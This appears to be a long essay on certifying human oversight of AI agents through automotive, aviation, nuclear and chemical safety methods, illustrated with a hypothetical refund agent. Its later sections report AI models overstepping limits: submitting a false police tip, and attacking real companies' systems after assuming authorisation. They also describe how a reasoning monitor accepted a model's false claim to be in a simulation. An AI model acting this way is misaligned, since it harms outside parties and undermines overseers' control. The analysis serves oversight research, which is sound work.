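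A fault that could kill someone in an everyday driving situation rates S3 for severity and E4 for exposure. If most drivers could not cope, it rates C3 for controllability, which brings the total to 10 and the safety level to D. If 99% could cope, it rates C1, and the total falls to 8 and the level to B. An engineer who overestimates drivers will therefore build a less rigorous system. A company may make the same mistake if it tells a certifier that "a person approves every action" and uses that person as a reason to leave out hard limits.

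Monkhouse observes that the car industry often relies on experts to choose the controllability class. This was reasonable while cars changed slowly and the driver stayed in charge, because engineers could predict how drivers would react. For example, they could design an engine monitor to prevent acceleration from exceeding the driver's request by more than 1.5 metres per second squared for longer than one second, which kept the fault small enough for the driver to correct. The retailer could do something similar by slowing the refund agent to a rate its overseer can follow.

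In highly automated cars, the rating usually rises to C3, because the person inside may be unable to drive. Shinde and colleagues propose rating the car's own fallback system instead, by the probability that it brings the car to a safe condition in time. They also compare the fallback the designers claim with the one that tests support in actual road conditions, since a car can't pull over onto a blocked hard shoulder. An agent that works overnight with nobody on duty is in the same position, so a trial of its overseers would not show what happens during those hours.

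### Why twenty drivers

RESPONSE 3, a European code of practice for driver assistance systems, lets a manufacturer conclude that at least 85% of drivers can control a situation if all 20 representative drivers in a trial do so. Wiggerich used this rule in a study described below, reported in *Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments*. The 85% figure follows from a short calculation.

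If a share r of all drivers can control the situation, the chance that n randomly chosen drivers all succeed is rⁿ. If the true share is lower than r, the chance is lower still. To claim a share of at least r with confidence C, the tester therefore needs enough drivers to make such a lucky run unlikely:

rⁿ ≤ 1 − C, which gives n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(r)

For r = 0.85 and C = 0.95, the result is 18.4, so 19 drivers are enough, one fewer than the code's 20. Showing 90% at the same confidence takes 29 successes without a failure, and showing 99% takes 299.

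Galaske, Farid and Bengler report in *Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability* that manufacturers use the 20-driver trial to establish class C2, which requires at least 90% of drivers to keep control. Even if all 20 succeed, the trial supports that figure with only 88% confidence, short of the usual 95%. Establishing C1 at 95% confidence would take 299 drivers. According to earlier work the paper cites, the practical limit of such trials is about 90%.

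Good systems will also often fail under this rule. If 95% of drivers can control a situation, all 20 drivers in a trial will succeed only 36% of the time. A failed trial therefore means only that the trial did not support the claim of 85%, not that the true figure is lower. A tester can plan to allow one failure, but then needs 46 drivers instead of 29 to support a claim of 90%. Claims about very rare failures need far larger samples.

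The formula also assumes that the drivers represent the people who will use the system and that their results are independent. Twenty-nine successes by one gifted overseer would provide little evidence that other overseers could keep control.

### Expert judges and supervising drivers

A panel of experts would be cheaper than a large trial. Galaske and colleagues tested this approach in a BMW driving simulator with 33 people with little or no experience of driver assistance and 19 employees who had worked on controllability assessments. Each person drove through four critical situations twice. In two of them, an assistance system suddenly steered to the right on a straight road. In the other two, a warning sounded while the driver was busy with a visual puzzle, and the driver had to brake for an obstacle. After each event, they rated how disturbing it had been.

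The spread of the two groups' ratings differed significantly in only one of the eight runs, although the experts should have agreed more closely with one another if they were better judges. Repetition affected both groups about equally. The experts' typical rating was more severe in every run, but significantly so in only three. The study found the experts no more consistent, but it couldn't test whether they were more accurate because it had no independent measure of how controllable the situations were. It still gives a certifier little reason to accept a few specialists' opinion that an overseer would notice a fault.

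Wiggerich, of Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, observed how 39 people with no experience of continuous driver assistance behaved in a Tesla Model 3 on a closed track. Nineteen drove the car themselves, and twenty used Autopilot, which steered and controlled the speed while they kept their hands on the wheel and remained responsible for watching the road. All of them believed they were judging the car's comfort.

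For about 30 minutes, each participant followed another car round the track. Meanwhile, an experimenter moved a dummy obstacle from a tent into the lane. The car in front, travelling at 60 kilometres an hour, swerved about one second before it would have hit the obstacle. Autopilot could not avoid the collision by itself and gave no early warning, although an emergency warning and automatic braking came on if the driver reacted too late. Because of the shape of the track, an attentive driver could see the obstacle at least ten seconds before impact.

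Three of the 20 Autopilot drivers hit the obstacle, and none of the 19 manual drivers did. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.079), but the Autopilot drivers had clearly smaller safety margins. At their closest, they were on average 1.26 seconds from a collision, compared with 3.79 seconds for the manual drivers. Half of the Autopilot drivers, but no manual drivers, came within one second. Following distance may explain some of this gap, since Autopilot kept to its closest setting while the manual drivers chose their own distance.

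Autopilot failed the trial under the zero-failure rule. Its 17 successes out of 20 support a claim, at 95% confidence, that only about 66% of such drivers would avoid the obstacle. The manual group's 19 out of 19 are just enough to support 85%. This comparison is the most useful part of the design because it shows that people could manage the situation when driving manually and that the difficulty arose when they had to supervise. Checking that they were holding the wheel would not have revealed this problem.

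### How people watch agents

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the closest equivalent for AI agents. In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, shows the user a permission prompt before it acts. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding session and, partway through, changed the text of one prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study, but not that it was about their approvals.

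Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the car industry's thresholds applied, this result would fall in class C3 by a wide margin.

Anthropic published these figures to support a product change, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. In real use, people approve 97% of permission prompts, but this is weak evidence about their attention because most prompts are harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they may look more carefully at decisions that seem worth making. However, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later action. An overseer might rightly approve a plan to refund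 everyone whose parcel arrived late, and never see that the agent has entered the wrong amounts.

Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers caught only six commands that it missed, so using both would have blocked just under 90%. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that people who must constantly click "OK" will not keep an agent safe, but notes that the automatic check lets 11% through.

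People also miss faults when they have time to inspect finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks but broke one of the stated requirements. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants still fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

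Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, so even the most skilled group left many unfixed. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Success depended heavily on the type of defect, ranging from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Neither eye movements nor heart rate reliably showed who had found the defect, so camera footage of an overseer looking at the screen would be poor evidence of control.

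Dissanayake and colleagues also found signs that alertness fades quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects right after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly since the failure. The numbers are small and the mixes of tasks differed, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

Interviews suggest why people stop looking closely. One practitioner quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to deliver something. Others skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because there was too much of it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, most of them from one large technology company, and found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee of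 correct code, which can let silent defects through. Besides reviewing finished work, the developers restricted agents in advance, planned with them and watched them run, so a trial that tests only approvals could underestimate their control.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while highly experienced users did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but the figures don't show how many faults called for an interruption. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections, followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

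*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports a more encouraging result from an experiment in which people used websites with manipulative designs, such as those that steer a shopper towards an unwanted purchase. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising an agent, often because they ended the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. They also focused on the agent's chosen path and noticed less of the rest of the page.

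### A trial for overseers

A certifier could combine these methods. Suppose the retailer claims that at least 90% of its overseers would stop the refund agent during a particular kind of fraud. To support this at 95% confidence, the certifier would have to test 29 people and see all of them stop the agent.

The people tested should be the staff who will do the job, with the training they will normally get. Each should contribute only one result, because someone who has just caught a planted fault will be more alert for the next. If the retailer has only eight overseers and all eight succeed, the result supports only the claim that at least 69% of such staff would succeed. The retailer could train more people for the trial or make a weaker claim.

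The trial should take place during ordinary shifts, with the usual number of agents and the usual interruptions, and the fault should come after the overseer has settled into a routine. Staff would agree beforehand to unannounced tests over several months. The planted faults must be rare, because people who expect one every hour will look for it. To protect customers, the faulty agent would work in a copy of the payment system that looks the same as the real one on the overseer's screen.

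The planted fault could be a forged notice from head office that leads the agent to send a fraudster a £190 refund every minute, mixed in with legitimate refunds. No alarm would sound, and the agent's summary would show nothing wrong. An overseer who relied on that summary would have no independent view of the agent's actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only with an independent view.

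Before the trial, the certifier would write down what counts as success, such as the overseer revoking the agent's payment credentials before the fraudulent refunds exceed £2,000. The eleventh refund would cross that line, giving the overseer about ten minutes. At the agent's full speed of 40 refunds a minute, the overseer would have about 16 seconds, and the trial would mostly measure reaction time.

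A person who noticed the fraud could still be unable to control the agent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists several ways this can happen: the person may have no chance to act before the harm occurs, the agent may continue after an attempt to interrupt it, or nobody may be able to undo the result. The testers should record whether each overseer noticed the fault, chose the right response and made it take effect in time. The display may need improving if overseers notice the fault late, and the switch needs improving if a timely command has no effect.

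The trial should also include shifts without a planted fault, on which testers count unnecessary stops. Otherwise, an overseer who shuts the agent down at every surprise would pass while making the agent useless. A second group should process the same complaints by hand, like Wiggerich's manual drivers. If they also miss the forged notice, the fraud is hard for anyone to spot, and the retailer cannot blame the failure on supervision alone.

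Twenty-nine successes would support the claim only for the fault and way of working tested. Results varied widely across Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks, which is a reason to run separate trials for different faults. The retailer would also have to repeat the trials if it gave each overseer more agents. A zero-failure trial can end at the first failure, so the retailer could detect a bad arrangement with few participants. If overseers were as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's study, the first participant would have about an 86% chance of failing.

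## Operating envelopes: stating where a system may run

An overseer who can contain a fault while watching three agents may miss it while watching six, so anyone who claims a system is under control needs to state the conditions in which the claim holds. Engineers call this statement an operating envelope. It gives the range of conditions and actions within which they have shown a system to be acceptable.

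To build an operating envelope, engineers choose the variables that matter and set a limit on each. They leave a margin so that a small error does no harm, and decide how to detect when the system has left the envelope. They also define a fallback state, a condition judged safe, and move the system into it when that happens. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and automated driving have done this for years.

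### The flight envelope

A flight envelope diagram usually plots speed against load factor, as in the US Navy training text *Aero Chapter 01, General Aerodynamics Review*. Load factor is lift divided by weight. It is 1 in level flight and 2 in a level turn with 60 degrees of bank. Each diagram applies to a particular weight, configuration and altitude.

The limits on the two variables interact. The most lift a wing can produce grows with the square of the speed, and a pilot who demands more than that stalls the aircraft. If an aircraft stalls at 100 knots in level flight, the highest load factor it can reach at speed V is

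n = (V/100)²

At 150 knots this gives 2.25. If the structural limit is 2.5, the pilot can exceed it only above about 158 knots, because at lower speeds the aircraft stalls first. Separate limits on speed and load factor would wrongly include combinations such as 110 knots and a load factor of 2. Similarly, the refund agent's limits of £200 per refund and 40 refunds a minute may each look modest, but together they allow £8,000 a minute.

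The safety margin lies outside the envelope. American rules for large aeroplanes require the structure to withstand 1.5 times the highest load expected in service, so an aircraft with a limit of 2.5 g must survive 3.75 g. According to the Navy text, exceeding the ordinary limit may damage the aircraft, and exceeding the ultimate limit will break some part of it.

An aircraft has several envelopes, since it handles differently in cruise and on landing. Kwatny, Dongmo and colleagues add in *Aircraft Accident Prevention* that ice, faults or damage may change its behaviour so much that it needs a new envelope. A new model version or an extra tool could do the same to an AI deployment.

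Staying inside the envelope is also not enough, because an aircraft may be bound to leave it whatever the pilot does. Kwatny and colleagues therefore define a safe set, the largest controlled invariant set within the envelope, which contains the states from which the pilot can keep the aircraft inside. Strictly speaking, an aircraft outside the safe set is already out of control, even if the pilot may still recover it, so an alarm at the edge of the envelope would sound too late to prevent the loss of control.

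### Technical specifications for nuclear plants

The operating licence of an American nuclear power plant includes technical specifications, and section 50.36 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations prescribes what they must contain. Three of the required parts work together:

| Part | What it fixes | What follows a departure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | A bound on a variable, such as coolant pressure, that protects a barrier against the release of radioactivity | The operator shuts the reactor down and needs the regulator's permission to restart |
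| Limiting safety system setting | The point at which an automatic device acts | The device corrects the problem before the variable reaches the safety limit |
| Limiting condition for operation | The lowest acceptable performance of equipment needed for safety | The operator shuts down or follows an approved remedy until the equipment meets the condition |

In many pressurised-water reactors built by Westinghouse, for example, coolant pressure is normally about 2,235 pounds per square inch. The reactor shuts down automatically at about 2,385, and the safety limit is 2,735. The gap between the last two figures allows for instrument error and for the pressure to keep rising while the shutdown takes effect. In general,

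setting = limit − (fastest rise × delay) − measurement error

The refund agent has a daily limit of £20,000. Suppose two minutes pass between a payment and any stop a monitor triggers. If the agent were running at full speed, the monitor would have to act when the day's refunds reached £4,000. If the retailer slowed the agent to 10 refunds a minute, the monitor would not have to act until they reached £16,000.

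The limiting conditions for operation may be the most useful part for AI, because they apply to the safeguards. A reactor operator with a broken emergency pump has to act even if temperature and pressure are normal. By the same logic, the refund agent should stop when its log fails or its overseer goes home, even if it has made no mistakes. Section 50.36 also calls for surveillance requirements, which are regular tests, calibrations and inspections to check that the equipment still works and the plant is within its limits.

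### The operational design domain

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated vehicle is designed to work, such as certain roads, weather and times of day. Most of these conditions are external to the vehicle, so a car can leave its domain without malfunctioning, for example when it starts to snow. The car or its driver has to detect the change. The fallback is usually a safe stop.

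*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster et al., 2026) divides a domain into a taxonomy, which lists the variables and their ranges, and an ontology, which describes how the variables constrain one another, as when a car's speed limits how tightly it can turn. Engineers can often set the ranges easily, but the relations are much harder to define in advance, especially for something as complicated as weather. Europe's aviation safety agency has extended the concept of a domain to any AI-based system in its field.

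### Defining loss of control by counting departures

Envelopes can also help investigators decide whether a pilot lost control. Pilots use the term when an aircraft doesn't respond as they expect, so their reports depend on their experience. Wilborn and Foster (2004), in *Defining Commercial Transport Loss of Control*, proposed a numerical definition instead. They worked from 24 sets of flight data that an industry and government safety team had compiled on loss-of-control events. From these they chose ten variables and plotted them in pairs, which gave five envelopes:

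| Envelope | Variables |
|---|---|
| Adverse aerodynamics | Angle at which air meets the wing, against sideslip |
| Unusual attitude | Bank angle, against pitch angle |
| Structural integrity | Load factor, against airspeed |
| Dynamic pitch control | Pitch expected one second ahead, against the pilot's pitch command |
| Dynamic roll control | Bank expected one second ahead, against the pilot's roll command |

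The boundaries enclose what pilots should meet in normal flight, including the emergencies covered in manuals. The attitude limits are 45 degrees of bank to either side, 10 degrees nose-down and 25 degrees nose-up. Macedo, Bidinotto and Bromfield explain in *Loss of Control in Flight* that the two dynamic envelopes show whether the pilot's commands agree with the aircraft's motion. An aircraft that is banked 30 degrees and rolling further at 20 degrees a second will reach 50 degrees in one second if the roll continues. If the pilot is already holding the controls hard the other way, the aircraft isn't responding as commanded.

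Wilborn and Foster plotted the 24 flights and counted the envelopes each one left. They concluded that ordinary manoeuvres, even aggressive ones, rarely leave more than one. Under their rule, leaving two is borderline and leaving three or more counts as loss of control. The trouble started with a stall in 11 flights, a roll caused by sideslip in 6, another kind of roll in 3, an oscillation set up by the pilot's own corrections in 3, and a yaw in 1. However, they used the same 24 flights to define the envelopes and to check the threshold, so the good fit is not an independent test. Even if the rule had caught 24 out of 24 new cases, the calculation used for driver trials could show only that it catches at least 88% of such events.

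Using several envelopes guards against relying on a poor one. Kwatny and colleagues simulated an airliner in a steady turn with the controls fixed, using data from a 5.5% scale model. At 90 feet per second, the turn remained stable. At 87, the aircraft began to swing violently from side to side within 20 seconds, yet its path stayed well inside the adverse aerodynamics envelope. At 85, close to the stall, its motion became erratic and that envelope finally indicated a serious problem.

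Macedo and colleagues later compared the count with pilots' opinions. Six test pilots flew a simulated Boeing 777 with faults such as a failed engine or ice on the wings, and rated each task on the Cooper-Harper scale. Flights that left more envelopes tended to get worse ratings, but the correlation was weak to moderate, and the two methods often flagged different flights as having a control problem. These differences don't show which method was right, since a skilled pilot can struggle with an aircraft while keeping it inside every envelope.

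The method would be of limited use to a certifier before deployment. Kwatny and colleagues note that it can show when control was lost but not how ice or a jammed control surface would affect an aircraft that hasn't flown yet. Bromfield and Landry (2019), in *Loss of Control In Flight*, object that the method measures only outputs, which give little guidance on how to intervene.

Comparing command with response could still be useful for agents. If the overseer tells the refund agent to be stricter about electronics and its electronics refunds keep rising, a chart of the instructions and the refunds would show the conflict before the daily total looked unusual. The certifier would need records from many agents to decide how large a mismatch counts as loss of control.

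### Proposals for AI systems

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed operational design domains for AI systems in general, including models that handle both text and images. Khlaaf argued that such a model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its risk in the abstract, so an assessor has to specify the application and its conditions first. This was a position paper for the security company Trail of Bits, and it did not test the approach in an experiment.

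Khlaaf also distinguishes what a system is for from what it must not do. For example, an automated car may be required to get into the correct lane for a turn. A safety requirement might forbid it to cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. The safety requirement is measurable, and it applies even when the car is doing what its designers intended.

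Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, give a formal definition for company agents. Their agent operational envelope has five parts, written ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩:

- Π is the set of actions the agent may take.
- Σ is the set of subjects it may reason about.
- Φ is a set of safety properties that must always hold.
- Γ is the set of regulations that apply to its decisions.
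- Λ is its level of autonomy, from L0, where a person approves every action, to L3, where the agent acts alone and reports afterwards.

Their example is an agent that looks for money laundering. It may flag a transaction, file two kinds of report or refer a case to a person, but it may not approve a loan. One safety property is that it must never tell a suspect about a report. It works at L2, so it acts alone within its limits and asks for help when unsure.

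A record of the agent's work consists of states s and actions a. It complies with the envelope if, at every step i,

aᵢ is in Π, the subjects of sᵢ are in Σ, every property in Φ holds for sᵢ, and every rule in Γ holds for sᵢ and aᵢ.

This condition leaves out Λ, so an L2 agent that never asked for help could pass if each action was permitted and broke no rule. The five parts also include no margin and no fallback state, so a certifier would have to add both.

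Tuan and Sanyal derive the envelope from an ontology, which here means a structured description of an industry's concepts, roles and regulations (Christensen and colleagues use the word more narrowly). Software then generates test scenarios from the same description. Each regulation yields at least one case in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should detect a violation. If the rule has a numerical threshold, such as the $10,000 at which American banks must report cash transactions, the software adds cases just above and below it. The results support a "Trust Certificate", a software-verifiable record that links a particular version of the agent to the evidence about it. The verdict is approved, conditional or rejected.

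They evaluated the method with 1,800 scenarios covering financial technology, banking, insurance and healthcare in the United States and Vietnam. They compared the scenarios with 125 regulatory requirements and planted 25 faults. Scenarios generated from the ontology covered 48.3% of the requirements, against 33.1% for a common method that invents different types of customer. The advantage over asking a model to write scenarios was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A repetition with three model families, 5,400 scenarios in all, showed a similar advantage over the invented-customer method.

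The comparison measures how well the tests cover the regulations, not whether a certified agent stays inside its envelope. Even the best method left about half the requirements without a test. A certificate that doesn't list the untested requirements could give a false impression of safety.

Tuan and Sanyal also describe a real fault at a Vietnamese bank. During a trial that had no live effect, their agent handled 27 new customers correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a badly configured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Their simulation tests revealed the fault. A list of permitted actions wouldn't have, because screening names was the agent's job.

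Christensen and colleagues take the opposite approach and derive the domain from operating records. Each record of acceptable conditions becomes an anchor point xᵢ. For a single variable x, the method gives every anchor a bell-shaped score that falls with distance:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2s²)

where s is the width, which the method sets from the spacing of the records. It combines the scores as

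α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x))…

and counts x as inside the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold. If a condition known to be unacceptable scores too high, the method narrows the bells that contribute most until that condition falls outside.

Suppose the refund agent has worked well in hours with 20 and 30 complaints, the width is 5, and the threshold is 0.5. An hour with 25 complaints scores 0.85 and counts as inside the envelope, although the agent has never had such an hour. An hour with 45 scores 0.01 and counts as outside. The envelope's upper edge is at about 36 complaints.

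The researchers tested the method on artificial data and on one real case from aviation. Its main advantage is that it can capture relations between variables that no expert has written down. But its threshold is based on an accepted rate of wrongly excluding acceptable conditions, which is less dangerous than wrongly including dangerous ones. The method guarantees only that known bad examples stay outside the envelope, so it may still include other dangerous conditions. Somebody also has to decide which records were acceptable, and the conditions must be expressed as numbers. This is easy for complaints per hour, but there is no obvious way to do it for a forged notice from head office.

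### An envelope for the refund agent

The retailer might combine these ideas as follows:

| Variable | Limit | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Spend per refund | £200, and never more than the customer paid | Payment software |
| Spend per day | £20,000 | Payment software |
| Rate | 10 refunds a minute | Payment software |
| Destination | The card or account that paid for the order | Payment software |
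| Permissions | Read the record of the customer whose complaint is open, and email only that customer | Database and mail server |
| Network reach | The payment system, customer database and mail server | Firewall |
| Version | The model, instructions and tools that the certifier examined | Software that compares them with the approved copies |
| Safeguards | Log running, stop switch tested that day, overseer signed in and watching at most four agents | Software, in part |
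| Complaints | Genuine complaints about the retailer's own goods | Judgement |
| Merit | No more than 2% of decisions wrong in a daily sample | Staff who review the sample |
| Emails | Nothing false or misleading | Judgement |

In the fallback state, the agent has no payment or email credentials, the log is intact, and complaints go to a queue for staff. This state is safe only for a while. If 300 complaints arrive each day and staff can handle 50, 1,750 customers will be waiting after a week. The retailer needs either a limit on how long the fallback state lasts or more staff.

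Software can exactly enforce most of the limits above the last three rows, whatever the agent intends. The safeguards are a partial exception because software can confirm that an overseer has signed in, but not that they are paying attention. The last three limits, on complaints, merit and emails, depend on meaning. Another AI model could check them automatically, but it could also be wrong, perhaps about the same cases as the agent.

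The retailer can narrow this problem by separating the conditions for a refund that software can enforce from those it can't. Software can check a database and block a refund if the order doesn't exist, the returns period has ended, or the item has already been refunded, but it can't verify that a vase arrived broken.

For what remains, the retailer should assume the worst and see whether the firm limits still keep the damage tolerable. If the agent misjudged every complaint in a day, it could pay out at most £20,000. If that is too much, the retailer should lower the cap rather than rely on better judgement. The cap does not protect customers with valid claims, though, because an agent that refused everybody would spend nothing. One solution would be to let the agent approve claims but send every proposed refusal to a person.

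### A web form that no rule covered

Anthropic has reported failures that a better envelope might have prevented. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unplanned action, including one in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the details from Anthropic's account. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved killing and included a police tip form. The model filled it in, falsely suggesting it might have seen someone matching a description. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

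According to Bot Mutiny, Claude's instructions prohibited logins, new accounts, purchases, destructive submissions and the entry of personal data, but did not rule out submitting forms. Any envelope that lists only forbidden actions has this weakness, because whoever writes it must foresee every harmful action. If Π had instead listed permitted actions and left out form submission, the tip would have fallen outside the envelope.

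A list of permitted actions would have been hard to apply. A ban on all web forms would have stopped many harmless tasks, because a search box is also a form, and telling a search from a message to the police requires some understanding of the page. The evaluators could have avoided the problem by choosing the pages beforehand or using copies disconnected from the real sites.

The missing rule may also have made the event harder to detect, because a monitor that only compared Claude's actions with the listed prohibitions could easily have flagged nothing. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. That limit is much cruder than a rule about forms, but software can enforce it.

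### An isolated test that was online

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four took place during cybersecurity exercises in which the model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the prompts stated which systems were part of the exercise.

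The envelope therefore failed because its most important condition, isolation, did not hold and its boundary was missing. The Decoder reports that Anthropic at first attributed the incidents to operational errors and suggested that clearly stating which systems were in scope might have prevented them.

The later assessment gives less reason to trust such a statement. Anthropic reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack, partly because it could reach the company from the exercise network. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Stronger signs that the systems were real made Claude Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic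 now attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed.

A written boundary may therefore restrain one model but not another, and a certifier can't assume that a model's next version will respect it. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. For two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the figure was about 30%. Anthropic is unsure how well these figures carry over to real systems, because the models correctly said that their surroundings were simulated.

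Detection was slow here too. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of model activity and found three of the incidents. The fourth happened in January, but the company found it only in August, in records that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. It also found that a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. A monitor that checked only for connections to outside addresses would not have depended on that claim.

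Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have occurred if the exercises had been isolated as intended. A nuclear operator would treat that isolation as a condition for operation and test it regularly. Before each run, the evaluators could have used a simple program to try to reach an outside address from inside the exercise, and cancelled the run if it connected.

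## Whether there is time to intervene

A connection test can fail harmlessly because the agent hasn't started yet. Once an agent is working, the people responsible for it have to react to whatever their limits don't block, and reacting takes time. A certifier can compare that time with how long a fault takes to do irreversible harm. The deployment passes if

t_harm > t_detect + t_decide + t_act + t_effect + margin

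The time to intervene is counted from when the fault occurs, so it includes the time before anyone notices. The refund overseer has to notice the wrong payments, decide what to do and revoke the agent's credentials, and then the payment system has to stop accepting the credentials. The margin allows for errors in the estimates. This assumes that the stop command works, which needs a separate test.

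### When a chemical reactor loses its cooling

Chemists make this comparison before a plant runs a reaction for the first time. Many reactions release heat, and heat makes them go faster. If the cooling can't keep up, the reaction accelerates and may set off a second, more violent one. *A Brief Introduction to Chemical Reaction Optimization* calls this "thermal runaway" and considers it the greatest safety concern with organic processes. A reaction that seems harmless in a flask can run away in a large vessel, which has less cooling surface per litre, so chemists first measure the heat it releases in the laboratory.

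They then imagine that the cooling fails and no heat escapes. Masaryk University (2020), in a lecture on thermal safety, divides this scenario into six questions. Can the cooling system control the temperature in normal operation? How hot would the mixture get if the intended reaction ran away, and how hot if a secondary reaction followed? When would a cooling failure do the most damage? How fast would each runaway be?

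The adiabatic temperature rise, ΔT_ad, is how much the mixture would warm if it kept all the heat of the reaction. It equals the heat released per kilogram divided by the heat capacity. Only the reactants that haven't yet reacted can still release heat, so the highest temperature the intended reaction can reach after a cooling failure is

MTSR = T_p + X_ac × ΔT_ad

where T_p is the normal process temperature and X_ac is the unreacted fraction. MTSR stands for "maximum temperature of the synthesis reaction".

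The process-safety researcher Francis Stoessel sorted reactions into five criticality classes by comparing the MTSR with two other temperatures. One is the maximum technical temperature (MTT), often the boiling point, at which evaporation starts to carry heat away. The other, T_D24, is the temperature at which decomposition would take 24 hours to reach its fastest rate.

| Class | Order of temperatures | After the cooling fails |
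|---|---|---|
| 1 | MTSR < MTT < T_D24 | The mixture neither boils nor decomposes within a day |
| 2 | MTSR < T_D24 < MTT | The same, but boiling would come too late to prevent decomposition if the mixture got hotter |
| 3 | MTT < MTSR < T_D24 | The mixture boils, and the plant has to cope with the vapour |
| 4 | MTT < T_D24 < MTSR | Boiling may hold the temperature, but if it doesn't, decomposition follows |
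| 5 | T_D24 below both MTSR and MTT | Decomposition starts before boiling can help |

*Thermal Risk Evaluation of the Fluorobenzotriazolone Nitration Process* (Sheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to a reaction used in making pesticides. The reaction runs at 27.5 °C and has an adiabatic temperature rise of about 82 degrees, which gives an MTSR of 109 °C. This is above the T_D24 of about 96 °C and below the MTT of 320 °C, so the reaction belongs in class 5.

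Their MTSR assumes that none of the reactants have reacted when the cooling fails. If the plant added the acid slowly enough, and stopped as soon as the cooling failed, the unreacted fraction might never exceed 83%. The MTSR would then stay below T_D24, and the same chemistry would fall in class 2. A retailer that slows its refund agent similarly limits how much can go wrong before anyone responds.

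Chemists estimate the remaining time with the time to maximum rate:

TMR = c_p·R·T² / (q·E)

Here c_p is the heat capacity, R is the gas constant (8.314 J/mol·K), T is the starting temperature in kelvin, q is the initial heat output per kilogram, and E is the activation energy, which determines how strongly temperature affects the rate. Suppose c_p is 2,000 J/kg·K, T is 373 K (100 °C), q is 1 W/kg and E is 100 kJ/mol. Then

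TMR = 2,000 × 8.314 × 373² / (1 × 100,000) ≈ 23,100 seconds, or about 6.4 hours

According to the Masaryk lecture, a runaway is unlikely if staff have enough time to take emergency measures. Less than 8 hours is usually considered high risk, and this mixture leaves less than that.

The mixture at first warms by only 1.8 degrees an hour. Each rise of about 11.6 degrees makes the reaction roughly 2.7 times as fast, and dividing 11.6 by 1.8 gives the time to maximum rate (TMR), 6.4 hours. After three hours the mixture is only about 7 degrees warmer, so an operator could easily miss the problem until nearly half the time had gone. If the mixture had started 10 degrees hotter, it would have reached its maximum rate in about 2.9 hours. The operators' deadline comes before the TMR, when the mixture starts to produce heat faster than even restored cooling could remove it.

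### Why a nuclear reactor leaves time

In a nuclear reactor, each generation of neutrons splits atoms and releases the next. Reactivity, ρ, measures the surplus from one generation to the next. When it is positive, power grows exponentially, and the reactor period is the time in which power increases by a factor of about 2.7. For a small, constant reactivity, a United States Department of Energy handbook, DOE's *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)* (1993), gives the period as

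T = (β − ρ) / (λ·ρ)

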